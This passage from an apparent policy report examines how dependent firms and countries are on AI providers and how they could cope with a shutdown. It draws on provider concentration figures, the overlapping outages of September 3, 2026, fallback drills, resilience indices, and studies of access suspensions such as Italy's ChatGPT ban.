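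Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) gives newer figures. In August 2026, 43.8% of the US businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic and 39.8% paid OpenAI. These percentages can't go directly into the formula, because a business that pays both companies counts twice and one that pays neither is still in the denominator.

Tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, would measure the volume of work. There seems to be no count by provider for the whole market, though some routing services, which pass requests on to many different models, publish one for their own customers. Counting tokens instead of spending could change the results considerably. Suppose provider A takes 50% of spending and charges $2 per million tokens, B takes 30% and charges $1, and C takes 20% and charges $0.25. For every $100 customers spend, A processes 25 million tokens, B 30 million and C 80 million.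 C has the smallest share of spending but processes 59% of the tokens, and the HHI is 3,800 by spending and about 4,350 by tokens. Prices can also fall quickly, so a provider could lose spending share while doing as much work as before. Ramp's average price fell 41% between March and its September update, to $0.68 per million tokens.

Spending is probably the closest measure of V, since firms pay more for models that do more valuable work. The number of users shows how many people would have to switch providers in a shutdown, and token counts show whether the remaining providers would have the capacity to serve them.

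### Layers under the models

Rival model providers often rent from the same suppliers, so they can fail together, which an index of providers doesn't account for. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026), a blog post from an engineering society, divides an AI service into layers. Users see only the product layer, so they can't tell which layer broke when a prompt fails. Behind the product, the provider's own systems log users in and send each request to a model. Below those systems, large cloud companies supply computers and storage. An "edge" layer handles internet addresses, security checks and the delivery of web pages.

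Infrastructure failures have disrupted AI products several times. On July 23, 2026, botched network maintenance at an infrastructure supplier disrupted ChatGPT and other OpenAI services for nearly seven hours, with a partial recovery in the middle, according to an incident report by OpenAI (2026). The supplier's automatic defences against attack then caused a second wave of failures. When part of Amazon's cloud failed in October 2025, DW listed the AI search service Perplexity among the affected services, along with Snapchat and Duolingo.

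Suppose providers A, B and C each have a third of the model market. The HHI is 3 × 33.3² ≈ 3,333, and losing any one of them removes a third of the supply. Now suppose A and B both run on cloud X, while C runs on cloud Y. Cloud X carries two thirds of the work, so the HHI at the cloud layer is 66.7² + 33.3² ≈ 5,556. A failure at X disables two of the three providers.

The choice of backup matters even more than the index suggests. Suppose each cloud has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, each model provider has a 1% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to its cloud, and all these failures are independent. A firm that uses A with C as its backup loses both on about 0.04% of days. With B as its backup, it loses both on about 1.01% of days, or 25 times as often, although the model-layer HHI is 3,333 in either case.

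To calculate a cloud index for AI, an analyst would split each model provider's share among the clouds it runs on, total the pieces for each cloud, and add up the squares of those totals. Providers don't publish the split. Anthropic alone relies on Amazon, Google, Broadcom and Microsoft, as well as a data centre it rents from SpaceX, according to ITPro. The available figures cover all cloud computing. Synergy Research Group put Amazon at 29% of cloud infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft at 20% and Google at 13%. These three contribute 1,410 to the HHI, which makes the cloud market look less concentrated than the model market, but much of that spending is unrelated to AI.

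Chips are even more concentrated. Estimates of Nvidia's share of AI computing run from around 60% to over 80%, depending partly on how they treat the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Even a 60% share adds 3,600 to the index. But chips keep working if their maker stops shipping, so losing a chip supplier would hurt over months, as demand grew and old hardware wore out, whereas losing a cloud provider stops work within minutes. Combining the layers into a single score would hide that difference, so it is better to report an index for each layer, along with how quickly a failure there would be felt.

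### The overlapping failures of September 3, 2026

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT failed on the same Thursday morning in the United States, and Gemini users reported trouble too. Times in the table are in UTC, which was seven hours ahead of California.

| Service | Began | Ended | Duration | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | 2 h 53 min | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | 3 h 37 min | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
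| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 16:55 | 2 h 12 min | A routing error, fixed around 15:17 |
| Gemini | 14:45 | 15:15 | 30 min | None; Google reported no incident |

The start times for Claude and Grok come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, and the Gemini times come from *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) in the Slovenian magazine Monitor. ChatGPT's end time is less clear than the table suggests. OpenAI told reporters about a routing error lasting 34 minutes, and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) mentions a later period of errors. Pulsetic's copy of the status log, *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), shows one incident from 14:58 to 16:55. Ticong calculated in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026) that the three confirmed outages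 overlapped for 93 minutes. Counting only the routing error would cut the overlap to 34 minutes.

The failures were partial. Anthropic's list of affected models, preserved in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), includes its largest models (Mythos, Fable and several versions of Opus) but not the smaller Sonnet or Haiku. A blog post, The AI Downside's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026), reports that Sonnet kept working, though IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) records a separate 22-minute problem with it that day. Grok's European connection for business software also stayed up, according to *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok simultaneously hit by major outages*. For many Claude users, the nearest fallback was therefore a smaller Claude model, and no index of providers would measure that.

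The companies reported symptoms promptly on their status pages but said almost nothing about causes. Anthropic announced at 13:41 that it had identified the cause but never named it in its log. OpenAI gave no cause on its incident page either, and the routing error became public through the press. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, blamed Memphis without explaining what had gone wrong there. It also apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them, as Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) noted. Google's status page showed nothing, although outside monitoring found a short rise in failed requests to Gemini, according to Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (2026).

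People offered two main explanations: a fault in something the services shared, and users crowding onto whichever services were still up.

Claude and Grok quite likely failed because of a shared fault. They failed seven minutes apart, and ITPro had reported in May that Anthropic was renting all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. A failure at one site would also explain why some Claude models and Grok's European service kept working, and why Anthropic, which has other suppliers, recovered sooner. Claude's outage was recorded first, but status pages log when staff notice a problem, so a seven-minute gap means little. Anthropic has not confirmed the connection.

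The same fault doesn't obviously explain ChatGPT's failure, which came 80 minutes after Claude's. ChatGPT's errors sound more like the routing error OpenAI described than like crowding by users who had given up on Claude and Grok. The AI Downside describes "page not found" errors that depended on which account a person was using, whereas overloaded services usually become slow or turn some users away. OpenAI also fixed the routing error while Grok and two Claude models were still failing, when any crowding should have continued. Crowding could explain the delay, since users would take time to give up on Claude and Grok and the American working day was starting. A surge of traffic might have triggered the routing error or prolonged the later errors, but no public evidence shows that it did.

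The crowding explanation fits Gemini best. Gemini's half hour of trouble fell almost entirely within ChatGPT's routing failure, and ChatGPT has so many users that even a small fraction of them could overload a rival. Two minutes is very little time for users to switch, though, and a shared network fault would produce the same timing. Some of the Gemini complaints may have come from people who had heard that "AI is down". OpenAI and Google could settle the question with their traffic records, because crowding would have made requests to Gemini rise before errors did.

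Crowding matters for a deliberate shutdown even if it played no part that morning. Suppose three equal providers each have room for 20% more work than usual. If one disappears, the other two can absorb only 40% of its work. In the imaginary city of the first section, shutting down one provider cost $2 million a day because s was just 0.05. The survey of time savings implies that users working unaided would lose 26% of their output. If 60% of the provider's users had to work that way, s would be about 0.16 and the cost about $6 million a day.

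### Counting complaints

September 3 was unusual, but smaller disruptions have become common. Ookla, which runs the complaint site Downdetector, studied 3.72 million US user reports from January 1, 2025 to April 16, 2026, covering four AI products and two clouds. It counted a day as a strong disruption when a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. A date when two services had strong disruptions counts twice. The AI products had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the fourth quarter and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Microsoft's Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two.

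The rise probably overstates how much reliability worsened. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025, which lowered its median for the whole period and made later days more likely to cross the threshold. By March 2026 it averaged 2,830 reports a day, so if its median was below 283, an average day that month would have counted as a strong disruption. ChatGPT has the opposite problem because its baseline is higher, so a disruption can affect far more people without crossing the threshold. It also had four of the five largest spikes among the AI products.

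Complaint counts also depend on which users choose to report a problem. On September 3, Pulsetic logged at most 185 user reports an hour for Claude and 11 for ChatGPT and Codex, which can't reflect how many people lost access. Automated software that loses access files no reports. Outage trackers can also fail at the same time as the services they track. Downdetector had problems for 22 hours in November 2025 because of trouble at the network company Cloudflare, according to Pingoru's *Ookla Outage History*.

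Uptime Institute (2026) reports that Claude's connection for business software was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. Spread over the 39 "strong disruption days", that would be half an hour each. The two periods don't match exactly, but a "strong disruption day" clearly didn't mean that Claude was down all day.

Ookla's figures also show that disruptions on the same date are weak evidence of a shared cause. Claude had a strong disruption on 39 of the quarter's 90 days, so even if its problems were unrelated to ChatGPT's, any bad day for ChatGPT had a 43% chance of being a bad day for Claude too. The timing on September 3 suggests a link more strongly, because Claude and Grok failed within minutes of each other.

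### What lowers the risk

Many businesses already pay more than one AI provider. Ramp's figures imply that about 56% of the businesses in its data pay for AI. Since 43.8% pay Anthropic and 39.8% pay OpenAI, at least 27% must pay both, or about half of those that pay for AI. This is encouraging, but a business that pays both may still be unable to replace one with the other. For example, one team may rely on Claude for coding while another relies on ChatGPT for marketing.

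How fast a firm can switch depends mainly on what it has connected to the model. Built In's *What the ChatGPT Outage Reveals About How Workers Use It* reports that workers quickly found alternatives during a June 2025 outage, though some of these did less. Software tied to one provider is harder to move. Ticong points out that it switches automatically only if engineers have already set that up, and that coding tools may stay down until somebody reroutes them. Access rights, stored context and prompts written for one model can all make switching harder.

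Firms move work between models when they have time. The most advanced models' share of tokens in Ramp's data fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% by the September update, and some businesses told Ramp they had set cheaper models as the company-wide default. But these firms chose when to change and could often stay with the same provider, so the shift is weak evidence that they could change providers in an hour.

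Downloadable models offer a different kind of protection, because a firm that keeps a copy on its own machines can go on using it when the developer or a cloud fails. The firm needs hardware and staff to run the model, and often has to accept lower quality. Ramp found only 3.6% of businesses using open models, and considers even that too high because it counted customers of routing services, which also sell access to closed models. However, its method may miss firms that run open models on their own hardware. Firms that reach an open model through a routing service don't have the same protection, because they still depend on that service and on whichever cloud runs the model.

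How much each precaution helps depends on the kind of shutdown. A second provider helps if a government withdraws one company's models, provided the second has spare capacity and doesn't share the first one's cloud. Buying the same model through two clouds protects against a cloud failure but not against an order to withdraw the model, like the one Anthropic received in June. If the order covers all hosted models, neither precaution helps, but a copy of a model on the firm's own machines still works. If the order also forbids such copies, the firm has only ordinary software and its staff.

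## Testing whether work can continue without AI

A firm can test before a shutdown whether its staff and ordinary software would be enough to keep it running. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) adapts a procedure for this from British financial regulation. Banks there must identify their important services, set an *impact tolerance* for each (the most disruption it can bear), and show that they can stay within it. Most AI rules concern whether a system is accurate, fair and well documented, but Shelby argues that a system can meet all of those standards even if the firm cannot operate without it.

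### Sorting AI uses by criticality and replaceability

The procedure starts with a list of every AI component used in each important service. The list is often incomplete, because some AI comes built into purchased products or is added by a team that doesn't tell whoever maintains the list.

The firm then rates each use on criticality and substitutability. Criticality is how badly the service would suffer if the AI failed. Substitutability has three classes. A use is *substitutable* if the firm could switch to another model or provider with acceptable effort and delay. It is *degradable* if the service could fall back on something slower or cruder, such as staff or fixed rules, and stay within its tolerance. It is *irreducible* if no workable fallback exists. In the loss identity, s is close to 0 for substitutable uses, intermediate for degradable uses and close to 1 for irreducible uses.

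Together the two scales give four tiers. An imaginary hospital might have a use in each:

| AI use | Criticality | Fallback in the register | Class | Tier and treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing normal head scans at night | High | The radiologist on duty reads every scan | Irreducible | 1: inform the board, plan an exit, build a fallback |
| Checking prescriptions for dangerous combinations | High | Pharmacists and an older rule-based program | Degradable | 2: rehearse the fallback |
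| Searching millions of old notes for patients who suit a drug trial | Low | None | Irreducible | 3: make sure nothing critical comes to depend on it |
| Drafting appointment letters | Low | Another chatbot | Substitutable | 4: ordinary monitoring |

The first row can be right even though the register lists a fallback, because the fallback may not keep up with the work. Suppose five head scans arrive every hour and the AI clears two of them as normal. The radiologist, who can read four an hour, can handle the other three. Without the AI, all five need reading, so the backlog grows by one scan an hour. After four hours, a new scan waits an hour. If that is the longest wait the hospital can accept, the fallback fails halfway through an eight-hour night. Shelby calls such a fallback "fictional" because it exists on paper, but the organisation has not kept the people or skills it needs.

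The same use would count as degradable in a three-hour outage, and the letters are substitutable only while another provider is running. An organisation therefore needs to repeat the classification for each kind of shutdown it plans for. It should also keep the three classes separate when estimating costs, because tier 2 includes both critical uses that a rival model could take over at once and others that would continue with difficulty on paper.

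A use can also move between tiers. In one of Shelby's examples, a bank replaces its rule-based monitoring of transactions with machine learning. The new model is in tier 1 if the bank scraps the old rules. If the bank keeps them up to date, the model is degradable and in tier 2, but the bank has to maintain the old software as a backup.

### Switching the AI off

The classes are only opinions until they are tested, and the most direct test is to work without the AI for a while. *AI Play/Pause Days*, a guide from the software company Atlassian, describes an exercise in which teams of 3 to 15 people use AI as much as possible for one workday and do without it for another. The teams then compare their impressions, but they could also measure s. Suppose a team normally produces $10,000 of value a day, but on the day without AI it produces $7,500 and needs $500 of overtime. The loss is $3,000,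 so s is 0.3.

A one-day test without AI is probably too short, because people who know the AI will be back tomorrow can put off their hardest tasks, which makes the day easier than a real shutdown. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) proposes a more careful trial that would temporarily remove the tool to see whether work continues safely, and measure how long users take to restore acceptable performance after planted AI errors.

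No organisation seems to have published measured results from a drill that switched off only its AI. Hospitals have rehearsed losing their computer systems, which is a useful comparison, although losing patient records is usually worse than losing an AI tool that works on them. Six hospitals and other parts of Johns Hopkins took part in an outage drill with 600 active participants and 30 evaluators and controllers, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Operation Unplugged Reveals Strengths, Opportunities in Event of IT Outage*. They had more than four months to prepare, so the drill tested a shutdown with long advance warning.

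Fallbacks can have the same weakness as the system they replace. *Ready When the Lights Go Out* (California Hospital Association, 2025), a presentation on one drill programme, lists among its early lessons that the plans for working without computers had a single point of failure and needed other computer systems to be running. A fallback for an AI outage could fail the same way if, for example, staff can find the instructions for working by hand only through a chatbot.

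### Time, staff and errors

A drill is much more informative if observers record measurements. Orange County Health Care Agency's *Functional Exercise Evaluation Guide* (2026) is a scoring form for a drill in which a hospital takes its records offline. Evaluators note when each instruction arrives, when they see staff carry it out, and whether staff complete the task fully, partially or not at all. The difference between the two times shows how long staff take to restore that task by hand, and the hospital can compare this with its impact tolerance.

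*Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that turned off its information system from 2:00 to 3:30 in the morning for an upgrade. Staff used a separate emergency program and issued 22 orders for medicines and tests, which took an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds to complete. This is close to a best case, since the hospital had warned its departments, picked a quiet hour and prepared substitute software.

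Measuring only speed can miss the extra work people do to keep a service running. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* reports that when electronic records went down in several emergency departments, staff workload rose substantially but the effect on crowding varied. If a drill had recorded only waiting times, its organizers might have concluded that little had gone wrong. The extra effort belongs in s, and people may be unable to keep it up for a month.

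Often, fewer staff can still do the task than the plan lists. During a roughly month-long outage at the American hospital chain Ascension, nurses put together a crash course in paper charting on the first day because many newer colleagues had never done it, according to *Hard Reboot*, an article from the union National Nurses United. The imaginary hospital needs four pharmacists at all times to check prescriptions by hand, in three shifts a day. That makes 84 shifts a week, or about 17 people working five shifts each. If the plan lists 20 pharmacists but only 12 pass a test without the AI, those 12 can cover 60 shifts, or 71% of what the hospital needs.

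Some industries check this routinely. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) points out that US reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence, and that they also take an annual operating test. *When systems go dark*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes how a trainer and a new employee at Aspirus, a health system in the American Midwest, chart in parallel, one on paper and the other electronically, and then swap. The purpose is training, but comparing the two records would also reveal errors.

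Errors are the hardest of these to measure. In an abstract for the *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine*, Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019) compared the paper charts of 47 patients with their electronic prescriptions after an unplanned move to paper in intensive care at King's College Hospital in London. They found one missing allergy and 26 medication errors, more than one for every two patients, even though pharmacists had double-checked some of the charts. Errors per prescription, with and without the computer, would be easier to compare across hospitals.

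Where people check work for mistakes, Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors among correct cases and testing the same staff with and without the AI. The test must also count false alarms, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error. A standard measure of skill combines the two:

**d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct cases wrongly flagged)**

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. In their illustration, staff who wrongly flag 5% of correct cases catch 91.1% of errors with the AI and 50% without it, so d′ falls from 2.99 to 1.645. Without the AI, staff could catch 78.9% of errors if they wrongly flagged 20% of correct cases. Their d′ would still be 1.645, because they would be more cautious but no better at telling good work from bad. The extra false alarms would cause delays and repeated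 checks at the hospital.

Small tests give imprecise results. With 100 planted errors and 100 correct cases, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25, so staff who really catch 50% of errors could easily score from about 30% to 70% at the same false-alarm rate. Using 400 correct cases instead of 100 narrows the range to roughly 38% to 62%.

Testing staff only while the AI is running can rank organisations in the wrong order for how well they would cope without it. In Gan and Gan's model, an organisation with an excellent AI checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works, but only 21.5% when it first fails, because staff have stopped practising. With a mediocre checker, the organisation catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. These figures are simulated, but they show why the AI has to be off for at least part of the test.

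### Exercises across a whole sector

Financial supervisors test many firms together. In 2024 the Bank of England asked providers and users of wholesale payment services, which handle large transfers between institutions, to model a suspected cyber-attack on settlement. Some participants had not tested all the available workarounds, according to Financial Institutions News. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) reports that these services are so complex and customised that firms may be unable to replace them or move them elsewhere, which could make some of them irreducible in Shelby's terms.

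An earlier test, in 2022, covered retail payments. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* found that firms should plan to reduce the harm from a disruption as well as find another way to make payments. For example, a bank that cannot deliver someone's wages on time can offer credit until they arrive. This makes the knock-on losses, K, smaller even though the payment service is still down.

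Firms in both tests modelled a disruption without switching anything off. The Bank of England's *Thematic findings 2024 cyber stress test* describes the 2024 test as voluntary and exploratory. The current test concerns the failure of a cloud provider and another outside supplier, with findings due in summer 2027. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the 2027 test will include frontier AI, but mainly as a source of sophisticated cyber incidents. A bank could therefore do well in the 2027 test and still not know how it would cope without its own AI. This gap is notable because the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that AI is tying the financial system together more closely through common technologies and providers.

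Sector-wide tests matter because fallbacks that work for one organisation may not work for all of them at once. Suppose ten hospitals each plan to hire 20 temporary pharmacists from the same agency, which has 60. Each hospital would pass a drill held on its own, but in a national shutdown only three could carry out the plan. Shelby leaves open how to combine firms' own assessments with dependencies that no single firm can see. Regulators are better placed to see these dependencies. *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage* (Neely, 2026) explains that since July 2026, British regulators have directly overseen four cloud providers whose failure could threaten the financial system. It also mentions that the online bank Monzo has built a completely separate backup bank, a fallback that shares much less with the original.

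### From organisations to a country

A national assessment needs a common set of indicators. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes one with three headings. *Vulnerability* covers background conditions that make harm more likely. *Coping capacity* covers the resources for responding immediately after a shock, and *adaptive capacity* covers longer-term measures to reduce the risk or prepare for it. The data can come from officials' questionnaires, expert judgement or published statistics.

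The framework measures how well a country could withstand people misusing AI for cyber, chemical or biological attacks. It does not measure how well the country could manage without AI, and its authors leave chronic over-reliance to future work. The headings still transfer well if the indicators change:

| Heading | Question for a shutdown | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | What would stop? | Critical uses with no fallback; concentration of providers at each layer |
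| Coping capacity | Would fallbacks work in the first days? | Share of fallbacks drilled in the past year; hours to restore service; staff who pass an unaided test; error rates by hand |
| Adaptive capacity | Is the country building better fallbacks? | Practice requirements; training places; investment in spare capacity and independent backups |

Most of the data for the middle row is not in any public dataset. Organisations could supply it from their drills, but they would have reason to report flattering results unless an outsider observed some of the drills.

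A further difficulty is judging whether a country's overall position is adequate. Gandhi and colleagues could not do this when they tried the original framework on Australia, because they lacked a defined target and a full set of figures for other countries. They found, for example, that Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but they did not attempt a total score.

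### Combining the indicators

Governments like a single number because they can track it and compare it with other countries' numbers. The usual method first puts every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100:

**Indicator score = 100 × (actual value − worst value) ÷ (best value − worst value)**

A country whose organisations have drilled 40% of their fallbacks scores 40, on a scale where 0 means they have drilled none and 100 means they have drilled all of them. The analyst then multiplies each indicator's score by its weight and adds up the results. The weights sum to 1. Every step involves a choice, but the weights are especially hard to justify because few countries have lost AI for long enough to show which indicators predict the damage.

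Averaging also lets strong results offset a disastrous one. Suppose two countries each score ten essential services on how well they would run without AI. In country A, nine services score 95 and emergency dispatch scores 5. In country B, all ten score 80.

| Method | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 86 | 80 |
| Average with a 1% weight on dispatch | 94 | 80 |
| Geometric mean | 71 | 80 |
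| Weakest service | 5 | 80 |

The simple average puts A ahead of B, even though an ambulance might not come in A. Weighting dispatch by its small share of GDP widens A's lead. The geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, penalises very low scores and puts B ahead, but A's score of 71 still seems respectable.

Real indices can also give high ratings where practice is weak. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, places Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15% of Australian government entities met the required security practices in 2024, as Gandhi and colleagues note.

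A "weakest service" rule gives a country the score of its worst service, so the failure cannot be hidden. But a country with nine failing services gets the same score as a country with one, and a single bad measurement can decide the result. The score also depends on which services are listed. If library reservations count as essential, a library with no fallback could reduce the country's score to zero. The rule therefore works best on a short list of services whose loss would endanger people, with a minimum standard for each.

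A dashboard keeps the numbers separate. It could list the services in a register of essential services, mark those that fall below the standard, and show when each fallback was last tested. A dashboard is harder to put in a headline or a league table, but an official deciding on a shutdown could act on it. In country A, the official would see that nine services could continue and that dispatchers need a working manual system before a shutdown.

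## What happened when people lost access to AI

Government actions and technical failures have cut off access to AI tools several times, and researchers have used these events to measure how much users' work suffered.

### How the comparison works

Comparing the same people before and after they lose a tool isn't enough, because other things change at the same time. Programmers might finish less during a ban simply because a public holiday fell in the same week. Researchers therefore subtract the change among similar people who kept the tool:

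**Effect of losing AI = (change among people who lost it) − (change among people who kept it)**

Suppose programmers in one country finish 50 tasks a week before an AI ban and 44 during it. Over the same period, programmers in a neighbouring country without a ban go from 48 to 46 because of a holiday that both countries share. The ban therefore reduces output by 6 − 2 = 4 tasks a week, or 8% of the normal 50.

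Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the ban, both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the groups followed similar trends in the weeks before the ban.

The result is an average over everyone in the affected group, including people who never used the tool. If only a third of the programmers used it and only they slowed down, the users' output fell by 24%.

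### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, it received a US government directive to stop all foreign nationals from using the model. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user until July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available, except for Mythos 5, a version of the same model that had fewer safeguards and that only a few partners could use.

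*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the suspension to test how much the model had helped programmers on GitHub. Programmers there propose changes to a project in "pull requests", and merging a request adds its changes to the project. Some requests written with Anthropic's coding agent list the model used in their description. Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8, the strongest model still available, and had never listed Fable 5 in a request.

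Access to Fable 5 raised the share of requests merged within seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, is −1.4 to +4.3. Fable 5 may therefore have made no difference, and a gain of much more than four points is unlikely.

The developers switched quickly. During the suspension, the share of their requests that specified Fable 5 fell from 82% to under 1%, while three quarters specified Opus 4.8, which had scored about 11 points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a standard test of coding ability. After Fable 5 came back, they chose it for only 27% of requests. New usage limits and the release of another Claude model may partly explain the lower share, but it also suggests that the developers hadn't struggled without Fable 5.

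Hua measured the loss of one model, not the loss of AI, because these developers kept a nearly equivalent model in the same tool. They had also merged about 93% of their requests within a week in the two weeks before Fable 5 came out, so even a perfect model could have added only seven points. In a sample of 2,019 requests, the developer who wrote the request also merged it in 95% of cases, so a merge shows that the developer considered the work finished. It doesn't show how good the code was or how long it took.

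People should have opened fewer requests if Opus 4.8 had slowed them down a lot. Each person opened an average of 4.8 requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. This is weak evidence against a large slowdown, but Hua had no reliable comparison group, because requests in the control group fell throughout the period for reasons related to how Hua had sampled it.

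The timing of the suspension also kept the measured loss small. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so no firm had reorganised its work around it or laid anyone off because of it. Hua also left out the first weekend after the shutdown, because requests from those days might contain code that Fable 5 had already written. That makes sense for comparing two models, but it excludes the days when any disruption from the sudden loss would have been worst.

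Ordinary upgrades gave a similar result. Hua followed 1,208 developers who moved to a newer Claude model at one of five releases in 2026, and the share merged changed by −0.9 percentage points (−1.9 to +0.2). Hua attributes this to developers mostly handing over tasks that the older model could already do. If so, withdrawing only the newest model should usually cost little, at least until people start giving it work that older models can't do.

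The study gives a rough value for s, the share that no fallback replaces. Developers did not use Fable 5 for everything even when they had it, so Hua also estimated the effect per request that used it at 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. Against a merge rate of 93%, that makes s about 0.03 and probably no more than 0.09. This relies on two big assumptions, that every merged change is equally valuable and that time doesn't matter.

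### Two studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the end of March 2023, and access returned on April 28. ChatGPT was then four months old and far weaker than current models, so the size of any effect is mainly of historical interest. The ban is still useful because two groups of researchers studied it on GitHub with the same basic method and reached different conclusions.

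*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) found that losing ChatGPT had no clear effect on Italian programmers' overall output, although fewer of them closed issues (reports of bugs or requests for improvements). Less experienced programmers became more productive. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found that output fell, most of all among the newest users.

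| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the ban and four after it began | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |
| Outcome | Whether a user produced anything that day | Number of projects started, changes saved and changes proposed each week |
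| Less experienced users | Accounts from 2017 or later, about half | The newest quarter of accounts |
| Effect on all users | None detected | −6.4% |
| Effect on less experienced users | +1.9 percentage points, on a base of 23% | −15.2% |

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the length of the two studies, since four days is too short to capture programming's cycles of design, coding and testing. But that can't be the whole explanation, because their own weekly figures show the largest drop, about 8%, in the first week of the ban, which includes all four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied.

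The choice of outcome could matter more. Someone who normally saves 20 changes a day and saves five during the ban still counts as "active" in a yes-or-no measure, but a count shows their output falling by three quarters. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they use counts. The remaining differences that could matter are the comparison countries, the inclusion of weekends, the definition of a beginner, and Bonabi and colleagues' statistical model, which gives more weight to people who produce a lot.

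The overall results may not conflict, because a true fall of 3% would fit both. Kreitmeir and Raschky's reported standard error gives a range from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%. The equivalent range for Bonabi and colleagues is a fall of about 2% to 10%.

The results for beginners are much harder to reconcile. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down, citing a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong, but they also allow that ChatGPT may have been a distraction. The effect they measured peaked two days after the ban began and then shrank, whereas Bonabi and colleagues found that the newest users had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. Bonabi and colleagues' study is more useful for estimating the cost of a shutdown because it covers the whole ban and measures how much people produced. But neither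 study measures the value of the code, and both cover only public projects.

Both groups agree that programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code as people type, but they disagree about other chatbots. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Claude and Google's Bard as accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues point out that neither had launched in Europe yet. Bonabi and colleagues also looked for signs that people had switched to Copilot. Output fell by 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects in other languages, which they treat as similar declines. One would expect a gap in this direction if Copilot reduced the losses, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell whether it did.

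People could also get around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in Italian searches for virtual private networks, which let users appear to be in another country. Both studies therefore measure the average loss across people who lost ChatGPT, people who kept it and people who had never used it. If a third of the programmers had used ChatGPT and lost it, a 6.4% fall overall would mean a fall of about 19% among those programmers.

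### Outages and new trading programs

A ban is a single event, so anything unusual about that month can distort the result. Outages are shorter but far more numerous. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) compiles a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and infrastructure providers since January 2025. At least one of 17 model developers had a disruption affecting programmers in 2,215 of the 15,600 hours studied (about 14%), counting only disruptions that lasted between one hour and a day.

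Wu matched the registry to automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain (a shared record of transactions that anyone can read). Some traders there run programs that buy an asset on one exchange and sell it for more on another within a single transaction. The blockchain records each new program and each trade, so Wu could measure building the software separately from running it.

An eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI reduced the number of operators releasing a new trading program to 67% of normal that day. The figures for the next three days were 82%, 66% and 123%. Wu suggests that the second dip came from programs that were still at an early stage when the outage hit, and that operators finished much of the delayed work on the last day.

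Programs that were already running kept working normally during outages. Trades that exploit price differences ran at 99% of their normal rate (interval 96% to 102%). These programs have to react within milliseconds, and a request to a hosted language model takes seconds, so they could not have been using one to choose their trades. "Sandwich" programs, which trade just before and after someone else's order to profit from the price movement, didn't slow down either.

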